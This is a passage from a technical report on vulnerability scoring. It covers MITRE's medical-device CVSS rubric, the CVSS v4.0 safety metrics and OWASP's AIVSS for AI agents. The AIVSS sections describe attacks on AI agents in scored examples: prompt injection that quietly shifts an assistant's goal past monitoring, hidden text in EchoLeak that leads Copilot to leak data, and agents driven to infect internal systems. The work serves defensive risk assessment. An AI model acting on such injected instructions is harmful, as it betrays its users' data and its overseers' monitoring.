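- whether a physical attack uses an ordinary control, such as a touch screen, or requires opening the device
- whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw on real systems
- how many of the six kinds of data are affected, once one of them is High

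No question in the rubric covers how many patients an attack could injure. Coley and Chase list this as a gap, using pacemakers as an example. A flaw in one implant affects one patient, but a flaw in the equipment that programs pacemakers could affect many.

The document also mistakenly swaps the Yes and No branches of the opening question for Report Confidence, and its text for Modified User Interaction gives a value of Yes, which CVSS doesn't have. Anyone using a calculator should check how it handles these questions. MITRE collects several calculators in *md-cvss-rubric-tools* and warns that FDA has not qualified them, so users should validate them against the rubric first.

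### An infusion pump's drug library

Coley and Chase describe scenarios without giving vectors or scores. One involves an infusion pump's drug library, which holds settings such as the minimum and maximum dose of each drug. An attacker can change the library, but a clinician has to approve the change on the pump's screen. If the change sets a false maximum, a typing error could cause an overdose without setting off a warning.

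To calculate a score, suppose also that the attacker reaches the pump over the hospital's IP network, doesn't need a login, and can alter the library but not read or block anything. The answers are then:

- **Attack Vector:** Network, because the attack uses IP (XAVN:Y and XAVT:Y).
- **Privileges Required:** None, because the attacker needs no authorisation.
- **User Interaction:** Required, because a clinician must approve the change.
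- **Scope:** Unchanged, because only the pump is affected.
- **Integrity:** High, because the altered library can change a patient's dose (XIT:H). Confidentiality and Availability are None.

Attack Complexity is harder to score. Coley and Chase's examples of unpredictable user error include a clinician who accepts a library change without checking it, which would make the value High. But they also tell analysts to leave user interaction out of this metric, so Low is the better value.

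The vector string is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N and the score is 6.5 (Medium). The email assistant that deletes an inbox has the same vector and score. One difference between the two records is the PIPS warning on the therapy question, but someone who reads only the score won't see it.

The Environmental metrics adjust the score for potential harm to the patient. Wrong therapy could be catastrophic, so the Integrity requirement is High and the Integrity weight rises from 0.56 to 0.84. Impact becomes 6.42 × 0.84 = 5.393. Adding an exploitability of 2.835 gives 8.228, which rounds up to 8.3 (High).

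### FDA's qualification and the two series of pilots

FDA announced on 20 October 2020 that it had qualified the rubric as a Medical Device Development Tool, which means that FDA accepts the evidence that the tool works for a stated purpose. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* limits that purpose to urgent disclosures of vulnerabilities, scored with CVSS v3.0, in devices already on the market. Anyone who publishes such a score should publish the vector string with it.

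The qualification excludes two uses. FDA does not want anyone to rely on the rubric for regulatory purposes when scoring chained attacks, because there is no accepted way to add up the risks of several flaws. It also rejects the rubric for applications to sell new devices. Some manufacturers had already used it there to justify their designs, but FDA thought the rubric showed little more than that a protection was better than nothing.

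MITRE ran the pilots itself. The first series involved two unnamed manufacturers of infusion pumps. Each scored two known flaws in its own products, plus one or two theoretical ones, first by its usual method and then with the rubric. The second series added two more manufacturers, whose products included insulin pumps, imaging equipment, heart implants, dialysis machines and programmers for nerve stimulators. In total, the participants scored seven actual flaws and seven theoretical ones.

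FDA lists the original and new scores for six of the actual flaws:

| Original score | Score with the rubric | Main changes in the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 (Medium) | 2.4 (Low) | Scope Unchanged, Confidentiality Low, Attack Complexity Low |
| 9.9 (Critical) | 9.9 (Critical) | None |
| 9.9 (Critical) | 10.0 (Critical) | Integrity and Availability High |
| 8.8 (High) | 7.6 (High) | Privileges Required Low, Confidentiality Low |
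| 5.3 (Medium) | 8.0 (High) | All three impacts High, Attack Complexity Low, User Interaction Required |
| 7.6 (High) | 6.8 (Medium) | Scope Unchanged |

The rubric lowered three scores, raised two and left one unchanged. In the case that rose from 5.3 to 8.0, the manufacturer's team had originally considered only what an outside researcher claimed, and the rubric's questions led them to consider harms that only they knew about.

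Participants said the new scores were more accurate, but they were judging their own second attempts. No one checked the scores against patient outcomes or with an independent panel. Participants also found the rubric more complex than CVSS alone, but better for focusing their discussions.

In three cases, two teams at the same manufacturer separately scored a flaw with the rubric. Their severity ratings matched each time, and FDA reports that their vectors differed in one value. For comparison, FDA looked at medical device flaws scored by both NVD and ICS-CERT, a US government response team for industrial equipment. About 37% of those pairs of vectors were identical, 26% differed in one value and roughly 40% differed in two or more. If each pair of teams had the same 63% chance of differing in at most one value, all three would do so by chance about one time in four. Colleagues who know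 the same product should also agree more often than two agencies do.

The printed results contain errors too. The third pair has identical vectors but different scores, 7.5 and 8.3. That vector scores 7.5, and setting Scope to Changed gives 8.3, so one letter in the printed vectors is probably wrong. Among the rescored flaws, the vector printed beside 10.0 scores 9.9. FDA called the data "relatively 'thin'" and expected to gather more of its own.

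### The rubric since 2020

On 3 February 2026, FDA issued *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, its current guidance for manufacturers seeking approval to sell a device, replacing a June 2025 version. The guidance's recommendations on security risk assessment mention neither CVSS nor the rubric. For judging how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw, the document refers manufacturers to FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already on the market, which, according to Coley and Chase, gives CVSS as an example of a suitable tool.

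FDA never qualified the rubric for new devices, so the silence doesn't mean that FDA has withdrawn it. The 2026 revision was also small. It replaced references to the old quality system rules with references to the new ones (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*).

In July 2026, Chase and Coley's web page for the rubric still mentioned no edition for CVSS v4.0. This may soon matter more, because Censinet, a vendor of risk software for hospitals, says that FDA recognised v4.0 in November 2023 and set a transition period for v3.1 that ends on 4 July 2027. If the vendor is right, manufacturers who move to v4.0 will be using a standard that the rubric's qualification doesn't cover.

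### An altered scan that misleads a triage model

The rubric has no example of a device that uses machine learning, so the following case is hypothetical and the answers are not MITRE's or FDA's.

A hospital uses software with an image model to check brain scans for bleeding. Scans with a suspected bleed go to the top of the radiologists' reading list. An attacker on the hospital network intercepts the copy of a scan sent to the software and alters it slightly so that the model misses a bleed. The radiologists read the unaltered original, but hours late. FDA's guidance supports considering such an attacker because it recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter traffic.

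| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack use an IP network? | Yes | Attack Vector Network |
| Can the attacker try it at will? | No, the attacker must first get between the scanner and the software | Attack Complexity High |
| Must the attacker have authorisation? | No | Privileges Required None |
| Must another person act? | Yes, someone has to scan a patient | User Interaction Required |
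| Can the attacker affect a component under a different authority? | No, only the software's result is wrong | Scope Unchanged |
| Can the attacker alter diagnosis data? | Low, because a priority flag only summarises the scan | |
| Can the attacker alter therapy? | High, because the patient's treatment starts late | Integrity High |
| Can the attacker alter clinical workflow? | Low, because the reading order changes | |
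| Can the attacker read or block anything through the model? | No | Confidentiality and Availability None |

The Base score is 5.3 (Medium). Because delayed therapy could be catastrophic, the Integrity requirement is High, which raises the score to 7.1 (High).

The therapy question affects the score most. Without it, an analyst who saw the attack only as one wrong label might enter Low for Integrity and get 3.1, in the Low band. The phrase "data or functionality" also helps, because an attacker who misleads a model interferes with diagnosis even without changing a stored result. The PIPS warnings on all three altered categories direct the manufacturer to clinicians, who can say how long a patient with a bleed can wait.

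Scope is less clear. In one of Coley and Chase's examples, a home monitor passes false heart data to a hospital, and Scope is Unchanged because the monitor is the only component affected. The triage software is similar. But elsewhere they count a system as affected if its essential performance depends on information from the vulnerable component, and the reading list could be such a system. With Scope Changed, the Base score would be 6.1 and the adjusted score 8.2.

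Other parts of the rubric assume an ordinary coding flaw. Coley and Chase tell analysts to score the root cause, not the particular attack. In this example, the root cause could be the unprotected connection, because an attacker who can alter scans could also replace one with a healthy person's scan without exploiting the model's weakness. Requiring the scanner to sign its images digitally would stop both attacks.

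The root cause is harder to name if the attacker can only leave a small object in the scanner's field of view. The weakness is then in what the model learned, so neither signing nor a login helps. The Attack Vector questions fit this attack as poorly as FIRST's definitions fit a sticker on a road sign. Because the attack involves no protocol and no physical contact, the diagram leads to Local, which Coley and Chase describe as having "logon or shell access", although this attacker has neither.

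The rubric doesn't separate an attack from the model's ordinary mistakes. A triage model misses some bleeds even without an attacker, and a hospital may already guard against this, for example by requiring radiologists to read every brain scan within minutes. That rule could justify rating Modified Integrity as Low, and if the hospital also judged the remaining effect serious rather than catastrophic, the score would fall from 7.1 to 3.1. But the measures Coley and Chase suggest for protecting integrity are file permissions, signatures and similar controls, so an analyst would have to think of the reading rule on their own. The rubric also has no question about how often the attack succeeds, beyond the choice between Low and High complexity.

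### Safety in CVSS v4.0

CVSS v2 had a metric called Collateral Damage Potential that covered loss of life, and v3.0 dropped it. CVSS v4.0 covers injury in two separate places, only one of which affects the score. MPO, a trade magazine for device makers, instead describes v4.0 as restoring the v2 metric under a new name.

The first is a Supplemental metric called Safety. FIRST bases it on the consequence categories in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Its value is Present if exploitation could cause major injury to at least one person, or worse, and Negligible if it could cause minor injuries at most. A manufacturer can use it to warn customers, but according to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), Supplemental metrics don't change the score.

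The second is an extra value, also called Safety, for integrity and availability in subsequent systems. It exists only in the Environmental group, as MSI:S and MSA:S, so the customer normally has to enter it. The threshold is again major injury, and the person at risk counts as part of the subsequent system. EQ4 groups the metrics for harm to subsequent systems, and either value moves the flaw to its most severe level, which no Base value can reach.

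The altered scan has the v4.0 Base vector AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P/VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N. Attack Requirements is Present because the attacker must get into the path of the traffic. The macrovector is 111200 and the score is 6.0, exactly as for the email assistant that deletes an inbox only some of the time. Entering MSI:S changes the calculation as follows:

- The macrovector becomes 111000, which FIRST's lookup table lists at 8.9.
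- In EQ4, the flaw is five of a possible six steps below the most severe vector. The next macrovector down scores 7.4, so the deduction is five sixths of 1.5, or 1.25.
- In the joint group for the vulnerable system's impacts, it is three of eight steps down, and the next macrovector scores 7.8. The deduction is three eighths of 1.1, or 0.41.
- Two other groups deduct nothing, so the average deduction is 0.42 and the score is 8.5 (High).

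The same method gives scores for the drug library and for the printed patch on a road sign. User Interaction is Active for the drug library because the clinician must approve the change. The second column uses the High Integrity requirement of v3.x.

| Flaw | v3.x Base | v3.x, requirement High | v4.0 Base | v4.0 with MSI:S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug library | 6.5 (Medium) | 8.3 (High) | 6.9 (Medium) | 9.2 (Critical) |
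| Altered scan | 5.3 (Medium) | 7.1 (High) | 6.0 (Medium) | 8.5 (High) |
| Printed patch | 5.7 (Medium) | 7.5 (High) | 6.9 (Medium) | 9.2 (Critical) |

The safety value raises these scores by 2.3 to 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the requirement in v3.x. It also separates the scan from the inbox more reliably. In v3.x, the inbox's owner could claim a High requirement because losing the mail would ruin the business, and would then get the same 7.1 as the hospital. In v4.0, the requirement is High by default, and a business loss doesn't qualify for the safety value.

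The safety value is still coarse, since one broken leg and a hundred deaths both qualify. If the hospital never enters MSI:S, it will work from the published 6.0, even when the manufacturer has set the Supplemental metric to Present.

The confidentiality metric has no safety value, but Coley and Chase attach a PIPS warning to stolen passwords and keys because an attacker may later use them to interfere with a device.

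A hospital can use the rubric's questions to decide whether to enter the safety value, MSI:S, although FDA hasn't qualified this use. For the altered scan, the therapy question prompts the hospital to ask clinicians how much harm a late reading would do. If that harm includes death or major injury, MSI:S applies.

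## Scoring AI agents with OWASP's AIVSS

A prompt injection can do more damage in an agent that sends email and edits databases than in a chatbot that only answers questions. OWASP designed its scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, to reflect that difference. AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS v4.0 score and adds to it based on what the agent can do, such as act without approval or remember earlier sessions. The final score uses the same 0 to 10 scale and severity bands as CVSS.

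### From models in general to agents

The first draft, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, covered all kinds of AI systems, with a focus on language models and cloud services. It kept the exploitability weights of CVSS v3.1 and added nine metrics specific to AI, including model robustness, data sensitivity and ethical implications. Scorers rated several aspects of each metric from 0 to 1, with higher values for worse security. For example, a model easily fooled by small changes to an image scored 0.8 for evasion resistance, one aspect of model robustness.

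The draft multiplied the nine metrics together, then multiplied the product by up to 1.5 for a complex model. Each metric below 1 shrinks the product, so nine metrics of 0.5 would give about 0.002, and a single 0 would make the product 0 regardless of the other eight.

Version 0.5 dropped these metrics and covered only agents. It was released on 30 July 2025, according to TrustThink's catalogue entry *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025). The entry still lists model robustness among the system's factors, but the v0.5 document has no such factor. In *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, Huang announced the version on the project's behalf as an initial release by more than 100 experts and asked others to contribute.

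OWASP gave two reasons for concentrating on agents. Agents differ fundamentally from older machine learning models and chatbots because they plan, use outside tools and act with little supervision. They were also spreading fast. The research firm Gartner expected the share of business applications with agent features to grow from under 1% in 2024 to 33% by 2028.

The v0.5 score was the average of the CVSS score and the sum of ten factors describing the agent, multiplied by a threat multiplier that was normally 0.97. OWASP gave the two equal weight on the principle that the flaw matters as much as the agent around it. But averaging lowers the score when the factor sum is below the CVSS score. In one example, a compromised open-source library lets an attacker take over the machine that runs the agent. The flaw's CVSS score was 9.3, but the agent's factor sum was only 1.0, so the AIVSS score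 was 5.0 (Medium). OWASP considered this reduction correct, but a Medium rating is hard to accept when the attacker controls the whole machine.

In November 2025 the system was a draft, with version 1.0 due the following year, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. This version replaced the average with an uplift that can only raise the CVSS score, and it took in more than 1,000 public comments on v0.5. Version 1.0 does not appear to have come out by early October 2026.

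### How version 0.8 calculates a score

A scorer first calculates the flaw's CVSS v4.0 Base score. OWASP does not accept v3.1 scores, because the two versions structure their metrics differently. The scorer then rates the agent on ten factors, separately for each flaw.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | The agent acts alone only where little is at stake | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems |
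| Tools | None, or read-only | Reading and writing within tight limits | Broad, powerful access, such as to cloud systems or databases |
| Language | Only structured inputs control the agent | Natural language for looking things up and answering | Natural language directly drives planning and tool use |
| Context | No information about its surroundings | Narrow signals, such as one user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
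| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary within strict guardrails | Results vary widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full logs of its decisions | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts for one session | Memory lasts across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switches between accounts | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts |
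| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The factor sum therefore ranges from 0 to 10. The rest of the calculation takes two lines:

```
Uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor
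```

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97, close to 1.00, because an attack on an agent is often text that anyone can copy, and because attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. The multiplier affects only the uplift. A scorer who also lowers Exploit Maturity in the CVSS vector counts the same fact twice.

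The mitigation factor is 1.00 if defences are absent or weak, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong, meaning validated and consistently effective in real use. The default is 1.00 because defences for agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass. The final score is rounded to the nearest tenth.

OWASP works through one example for each of its ten core risks, always with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation. Goal manipulation has the largest uplift. In that example, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running assistant, so that it gives inaccurate answers without setting off monitoring alarms. The CVSS score is 2.1 (Low). Language, Context, Non-determinism, Opacity, Persistence and Self-modification are each 1, Autonomy is 0.5, and the other three are 0, for a sum of 6.5.

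- Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
- AIVSS = 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 (High)

In the tool misuse example, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an internet-facing agent with access to internal code generation tools, and the agent infects internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9.0.

- Uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52
- AIVSS = 9.4 + 0.52 = 9.92, which rounds to 9.9 (Critical)

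The tool misuse agent is much more powerful than the assistant, but its uplift is about a tenth as large because its base score is already 9.4 and the maximum is 10.

OWASP treats a large uplift on a low base score as a sign that the agent's design is the main risk, and in that case advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. This advice is sensible for flaws that retraining can't fully remove. Limiting the assistant's memory to one session and having a human approve its actions would lower the factor sum to 5.5 and the score to 6.3 (Medium).

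### EchoLeak under AIVSS

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has official scores only in CVSS v3.1. Its v4.0 Base score is between 7.1 and 9.2, depending on where the scorer draws the system boundary and how they set User Interaction. The factor values below are estimates based on public descriptions of the attack, not values from OWASP. The two columns give a lower and a higher reading of the rubric.

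| Factor | Lower | Higher | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.5 | 1 | Copilot sent data out without approval, but only after a user asked it something |
| Tools | 0 | 0.5 | It mostly read files, though the data also went to an outside server |
| Language | 0.5 | 1 | Hidden text controlled what it looked up, and arguably what it did |
| Context | 0.5 | 1 | It drew on the user's mail and documents |
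| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 1 | How strict its guardrails were |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 1 | How fully Microsoft could trace its decisions |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 1 | Whether stored chat histories count as long-term memory |
| Identity | 0 | 0.5 | It worked with the permissions of whoever asked |
| Multi-agent, Self-modification | 0 | 0 | Neither played a part in the attack |
| **Sum** | **3.0** | **7.0** | |

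With a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, the scores are as follows.

| System boundary and User Interaction | CVSS v4.0 | AIVSS, sum 3.0 | AIVSS, sum 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's boundary, None | 9.2 (Critical) | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.7 (Critical) |
| NVD's boundary, None | 8.7 (High) | 9.1 (Critical) | 9.6 (Critical) |
| Microsoft's boundary, Passive | 8.3 (High) | 8.8 (High) | 9.5 (Critical) |
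| NVD's boundary, Passive | 7.1 (High) | 7.9 (High) | 9.1 (Critical) |

On the higher reading, EchoLeak is Critical whichever CVSS vector the scorer starts from. The uplift shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 2.1 points to 0.6. Nobody has yet settled whether Copilot and SharePoint are one system, but the answer now affects the score less.

The threat multiplier is also open to dispute. Microsoft recorded the exploit code as unproven, which could justify 0.50. Using 0.50 would lower the higher reading in the last row from 9.1 to 8.1.

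### How the uplift compresses scores

The formula is easier to understand in another form. Let f be the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Before mitigation, the score is then:

```
AIVSS = (1 − f) × base + f × 10
```

This is a weighted average of the base score and 10. The more capable the agent, the less weight the base score gets. The next table shows the effect with a threat multiplier of 0.97. Its figures come from putting other values into OWASP's formula, and OWASP did not publish them.

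| CVSS base | Factor sum 3 | Factor sum 6.5 | Factor sum 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| 2.1 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 9.7 |

In an agent with a factor sum of 9, a flaw with a CVSS base score of 2.1 becomes Critical under AIVSS. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot write something offensive has a base score of 0.0, which becomes 8.7 in the same agent. The formula has no exception for a base score of 0.0, and OWASP's standard report format accepts one, though most scorers would presumably leave such a finding out.

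The published examples show the same compression. The table lists the factor sum and score in both versions for each of the ten core risks.

| Core risk | CVSS base | v0.5 sum | v0.5 score | v0.8 sum | v0.8 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 (8.3 in v0.5) | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
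| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain risk | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

By their current CVSS scores, three of the ten are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS v0.8, seven are Critical and three are High.

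This is partly because OWASP chose serious risks and imagined powerful agents for its examples. But even the lowest factor sum among them, 6.5, raises any flaw with a base score of 1.8 or more to at least High. A company with several such agents would see almost all their flaws rated High or Critical until it took its defences into account.

OWASP expects the uplift to "significantly reshuffle the rank order" of findings, and tells users to prioritise by AIVSS instead of CVSS. In its own examples, only one pair changes places, with cascading failures (9.4) overtaking identity impersonation (9.3). AIVSS can reorder flaws only when their factor sums or multipliers differ. Flaws in the same agent can get the same factor values, in which case their order cannot change before mitigation, so AIVSS is more useful for comparing agents than for sorting the flaws in one of them.

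### Counting the same feature twice

To justify the uplift, OWASP compares an SQL injection in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. It says the agent makes the flaw catastrophic. But a CVSS scorer would normally set Confidentiality to High even for the reporting tool, because the attacker can read the database. The agent might save the attacker some work, which CVSS doesn't measure, but the data lost may be the same.

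CVSS v4.0 can also record part of what an agent adds. OWASP tells scorers to assess harm to subsequent systems by considering everything the agent can reach through its tools and other agents. In the tool misuse example, the losses in subsequent systems are rated High because the agent is connected to internal development tools. The same connections also support scores of 1 for both Tools and Multi-agent. Counting them twice has a small effect at a base score of 9.4, but the effect grows as the base score falls.

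A safeguard can also count more than once. Suppose the email assistant that deletes an inbox has a CVSS score of 7.1 and a factor sum of 6.0, with Autonomy at 1. The AIVSS score is 8.8. If the developers add a confirmation step, Autonomy falls to 0 and the AIVSS score falls to 8.5. If the scorer also treats the step as a partial mitigation, the AIVSS score falls to 7.1. The step also changes User Interaction from Passive to Active in CVSS, which can lower the CVSS score.

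Flaws in ordinary classifiers have the opposite problem, because no factor measures how easily an attacker can fool the model. An image model in a malware filter might get 1 for Autonomy, since it lets files through without human approval, 1 for Opacity, and 0 for everything else. An adversarial example with a base score of 8.7 then scores 9.0, which moves it from High to Critical. The first draft had a separate metric for the model's robustness, but robustness has no effect on this uplift.

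### Mitigation and the supposed floor

OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor". The uplift never takes the score below that floor, but the mitigation factor can, because it scales both the CVSS score and the uplift. With strong mitigation, the highest possible score is 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is Medium. With partial mitigation, it is 8.3, so a partially mitigated flaw cannot be rated Critical.

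| Example | CVSS base | AIVSS, no mitigation | AIVSS, strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.9 (Critical) | 6.6 (Medium) |
| Supply chain risk | 9.3 (Critical) | 9.7 (Critical) | 6.5 (Medium) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 (Low) | 7.1 (High) | 4.7 (Medium) |

A score below the base can be reasonable. In CVSS, customers can use the Environmental metrics to lower a score to 0.0 if their defences remove the impact completely, but they have to say which metric a defence changes. AIVSS takes 33% off the score for any strong defence, whether it stops nearly every attack or barely qualifies as strong. Even with the strongest mitigation available, goal manipulation still scores more than twice its base.

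OWASP says 0.67 reflects its judgement that no defence can remove all the risk an agent's capabilities add. That is a reason to limit how far mitigation reduces the uplift, but it doesn't explain why the same multiplier should reduce the technical score. One way to keep the final score from falling below the base would be to multiply only the uplift, which would give 9.8 for tool misuse with strong mitigation.

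The mitigation strength a scorer chooses can change a finding's score by more than three points and move it two severity bands. The scorer may work for the company that built the agent. OWASP reduces the temptation to understate severity by making 1.00 the default and requiring scorers to demonstrate that their defences work, but it lets them decide what evidence is enough.

### Unreliable agents score higher

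The Non-determinism factor raises the score of an agent that may behave differently when given the same input. In CVSS v4.0, the same randomness can lower the base score, because a scorer can treat it as an obstacle to the attacker and set Attack Requirements to Present.

The net effect depends on the flaw. Suppose the other nine factors add up to 5.0 and the threat multiplier is 0.97. The agent in the first column always carries out the malicious instruction, while the agent in the second does so only sometimes, so it gets Attack Requirements Present and a Non-determinism value of 1.

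| Flaw | Attack always works | Attack works sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| An email assistant deletes the inbox | Base 7.1, AIVSS 8.5 | Base 6.0, AIVSS 8.3 |
| An attacker gains full control of the system | Base 9.3, AIVSS 9.6 | Base 9.2, AIVSS 9.7 |

Randomness lowers the first score and raises the second, even though it makes both attacks less reliable.

There is a good case for treating randomness as a danger, because developers who test a defence against an unpredictable agent can't be sure it will hold on the next attempt, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. OWASP similarly says that even validated defences cannot fully anticipate such behaviour. These arguments are strongest when attackers can retry easily.

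They are weaker when the attacker has only one chance. The factor also doesn't measure how often an attack works. An agent that deletes the inbox on 5% of attempts and one that deletes it on 95% are equally variable, so both could get the same value. OWASP calls for a shift from "exploitability" to "probability" in assessing agents, but its formula doesn't include a probability.

The examples also use the Non-determinism factor loosely. In the supply chain example, it is 1 because a backdoor may activate at random or on a trigger, but a backdoor with a fixed trigger is predictable to the attacker. In the impersonation example, it is 1 because the outcome depends on how the human victim responds.

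### How much depends on the scorer

OWASP scored the same supply chain attack very differently in two versions of AIVSS. Both versions describe a compromised open-source library that takes over the agent's host when the agent starts, and both give the same CVSS vector. In v0.5, OWASP set eight of the ten factors to 0, for a sum of 1.0, arguing that the agent was only the victim of an ordinary software flaw. In v0.8, seven factors are above 0 and the sum is 6.5. The rubric changed between the versions, and Language replaced a factor for planning, but Language is 0 in this example. Most of the difference comes from OWASP's changed view of which capabilities matter.

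The new sum hardly affects the v0.8 score because the base is 9.3. With the old sum, the score would be 9.4. The sum matters much more when the base is low. For example, goal manipulation would score 5.2 instead of 7.1 under the v0.8 formula if it kept its v0.5 sum of 4.0.

The factor values in v0.5 deserve little confidence. OWASP says it adjusted the factor sums "to align with the specified risk ranking", so the order of the results is not evidence that the method works. Seven of the ten printed sums also don't match the factors listed beside them. For tool misuse, the printed sum is 8.5 but the factors add up to 7.0, so the score should have been 8.0 instead of 8.7. The sums in v0.8 are all correct.

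Even so, the v0.8 goal manipulation example has two doubtful values. One is self-modification, which it sets to 1 because the assistant updates its own goal. The rubric gives a 1 only to agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, so changing an internal goal seems closer to 0.5. Using 0.5 would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7, and the severity from High to Medium.

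The other doubtful value is User Interaction in the CVSS vector, which OWASP sets to Active because the attacker has to hold a dialogue with the assistant. FIRST counts only interaction by people other than the attacker, so None is the better value if the attacker can change the goal alone. That change raises the base score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6 (or 8.5 with Self-modification at 0.5). This is the main example of an agent making a minor flaw serious, but much of the apparent effect comes from a base score that is probably too low.

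The tool misuse vector has the same problem. In v0.5, OWASP explained its Active value for User Interaction by saying that the attacker must submit the prompt. With None instead, the CVSS score is already 10.0, so AIVSS cannot raise it.

### OWASP's own warnings

OWASP describes AIVSS scores as ordinal, meaning that they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. It advises users not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. By this rule, the seven Critical examples are tied. OWASP considers a difference meaningful if it crosses a severity boundary, as with 6.8 and 7.2. Changing one factor by 0.5 can therefore change a finding's severity rating if its score is near a boundary, but otherwise makes no meaningful difference.

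The warning also applies to the AIVSS formula, which subtracts the CVSS base score from 10 and multiplies the difference by a percentage. This treats the difference as having a fixed meaning. But CVSS v4.0 scores come from experts' ranking of classes of flaws, so the distance between 9.4 and 10 has no fixed meaning either.

OWASP says AIVSS and CVSS scores are "not directly comparable", even though they share a scale and severity bands, so a security team should keep them in separate lists. In a mixed list, a flaw in an agent will usually rank above an equally severe flaw in a web server because only the agent flaw's score includes an uplift.

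Some of the numbers are provisional. OWASP calls 0.67 an initial value that its designers chose by consensus, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work. OWASP is also developing a decision-tree method, based on SSVC, to use alongside the scores.

### The contributor survey

In December 2025 OWASP asked contributors to rank the ten core risks by severity. They put access control violation first, followed by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation. Orchestration, tool misuse and memory manipulation came next, then supply chain risk and impersonation. Untraceability and cascading failures ranked lowest.

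The formula's results clearly differ from this ranking for two risks. Goal manipulation is in the contributors' top three but has the lowest AIVSS score, while cascading failures is near the bottom of their list but scores 9.4. This may be partly because contributors ranked whole categories, whereas each score is for a single scenario. The goal manipulation scenario has only Low impacts, and contributors may have been thinking of much worse ones.

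The survey respondents were contributors to the project, although OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal". The write-up omits the number of respondents. The average rankings of the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the possible range, which OWASP interprets as a sign that the risks are closely connected. But averages can also be close when respondents disagree, because high and low ranks cancel out. OWASP also says the result justifies a weighted approach, but all ten factors in the formula have the same weight.

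A better test would have separate teams score the same agent and compare their factor values, much as the medical device pilots did for MITRE's rubric. Another would compare the scores with the damage from real incidents, such as the number of records stolen.

Until there is evidence of that kind, the ten factors are more informative than the number they produce. A customer who sees that an agent scores 1 on both Autonomy and Tools knows which permissions to question. Publishing the factor sum and multipliers with the score is optional, whereas v0.5 always showed the CVSS score and the factor sum together. But OWASP's standard report format requires the CVSS vector, all ten factor values and the mitigation factor, so a supplier who uses AIVSS should publish the full report.

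## Choosing between CVSS and other rating schemes

A team that sorts flaws by rating needs a scheme that gives different ratings to flaws of different severity and leads two people who rate the same flaw to roughly the same answer. Researchers have tested whether schemes distinguish severity on attacks against language models, but they have tested agreement between raters mostly on ordinary software.

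### Fifty-six attacks under four schemes

Mansour Bahar and Wazan rated their 56 attacks under CVSS and three other schemes. The attacks fall into seven types: white-box jailbreaks, black-box jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, model inference (finding out whether particular data was in the training set) and poisoning.

The other three schemes produce different kinds of output:

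- DREAD, which Microsoft developed, is the average of five ratings from 1 to 10.
- OWASP Risk Rating has 15 factors on the same scale, grouped into likelihood and impact. Some concern business harm, such as damage to reputation.
- SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, is a decision tree that ends in an action.

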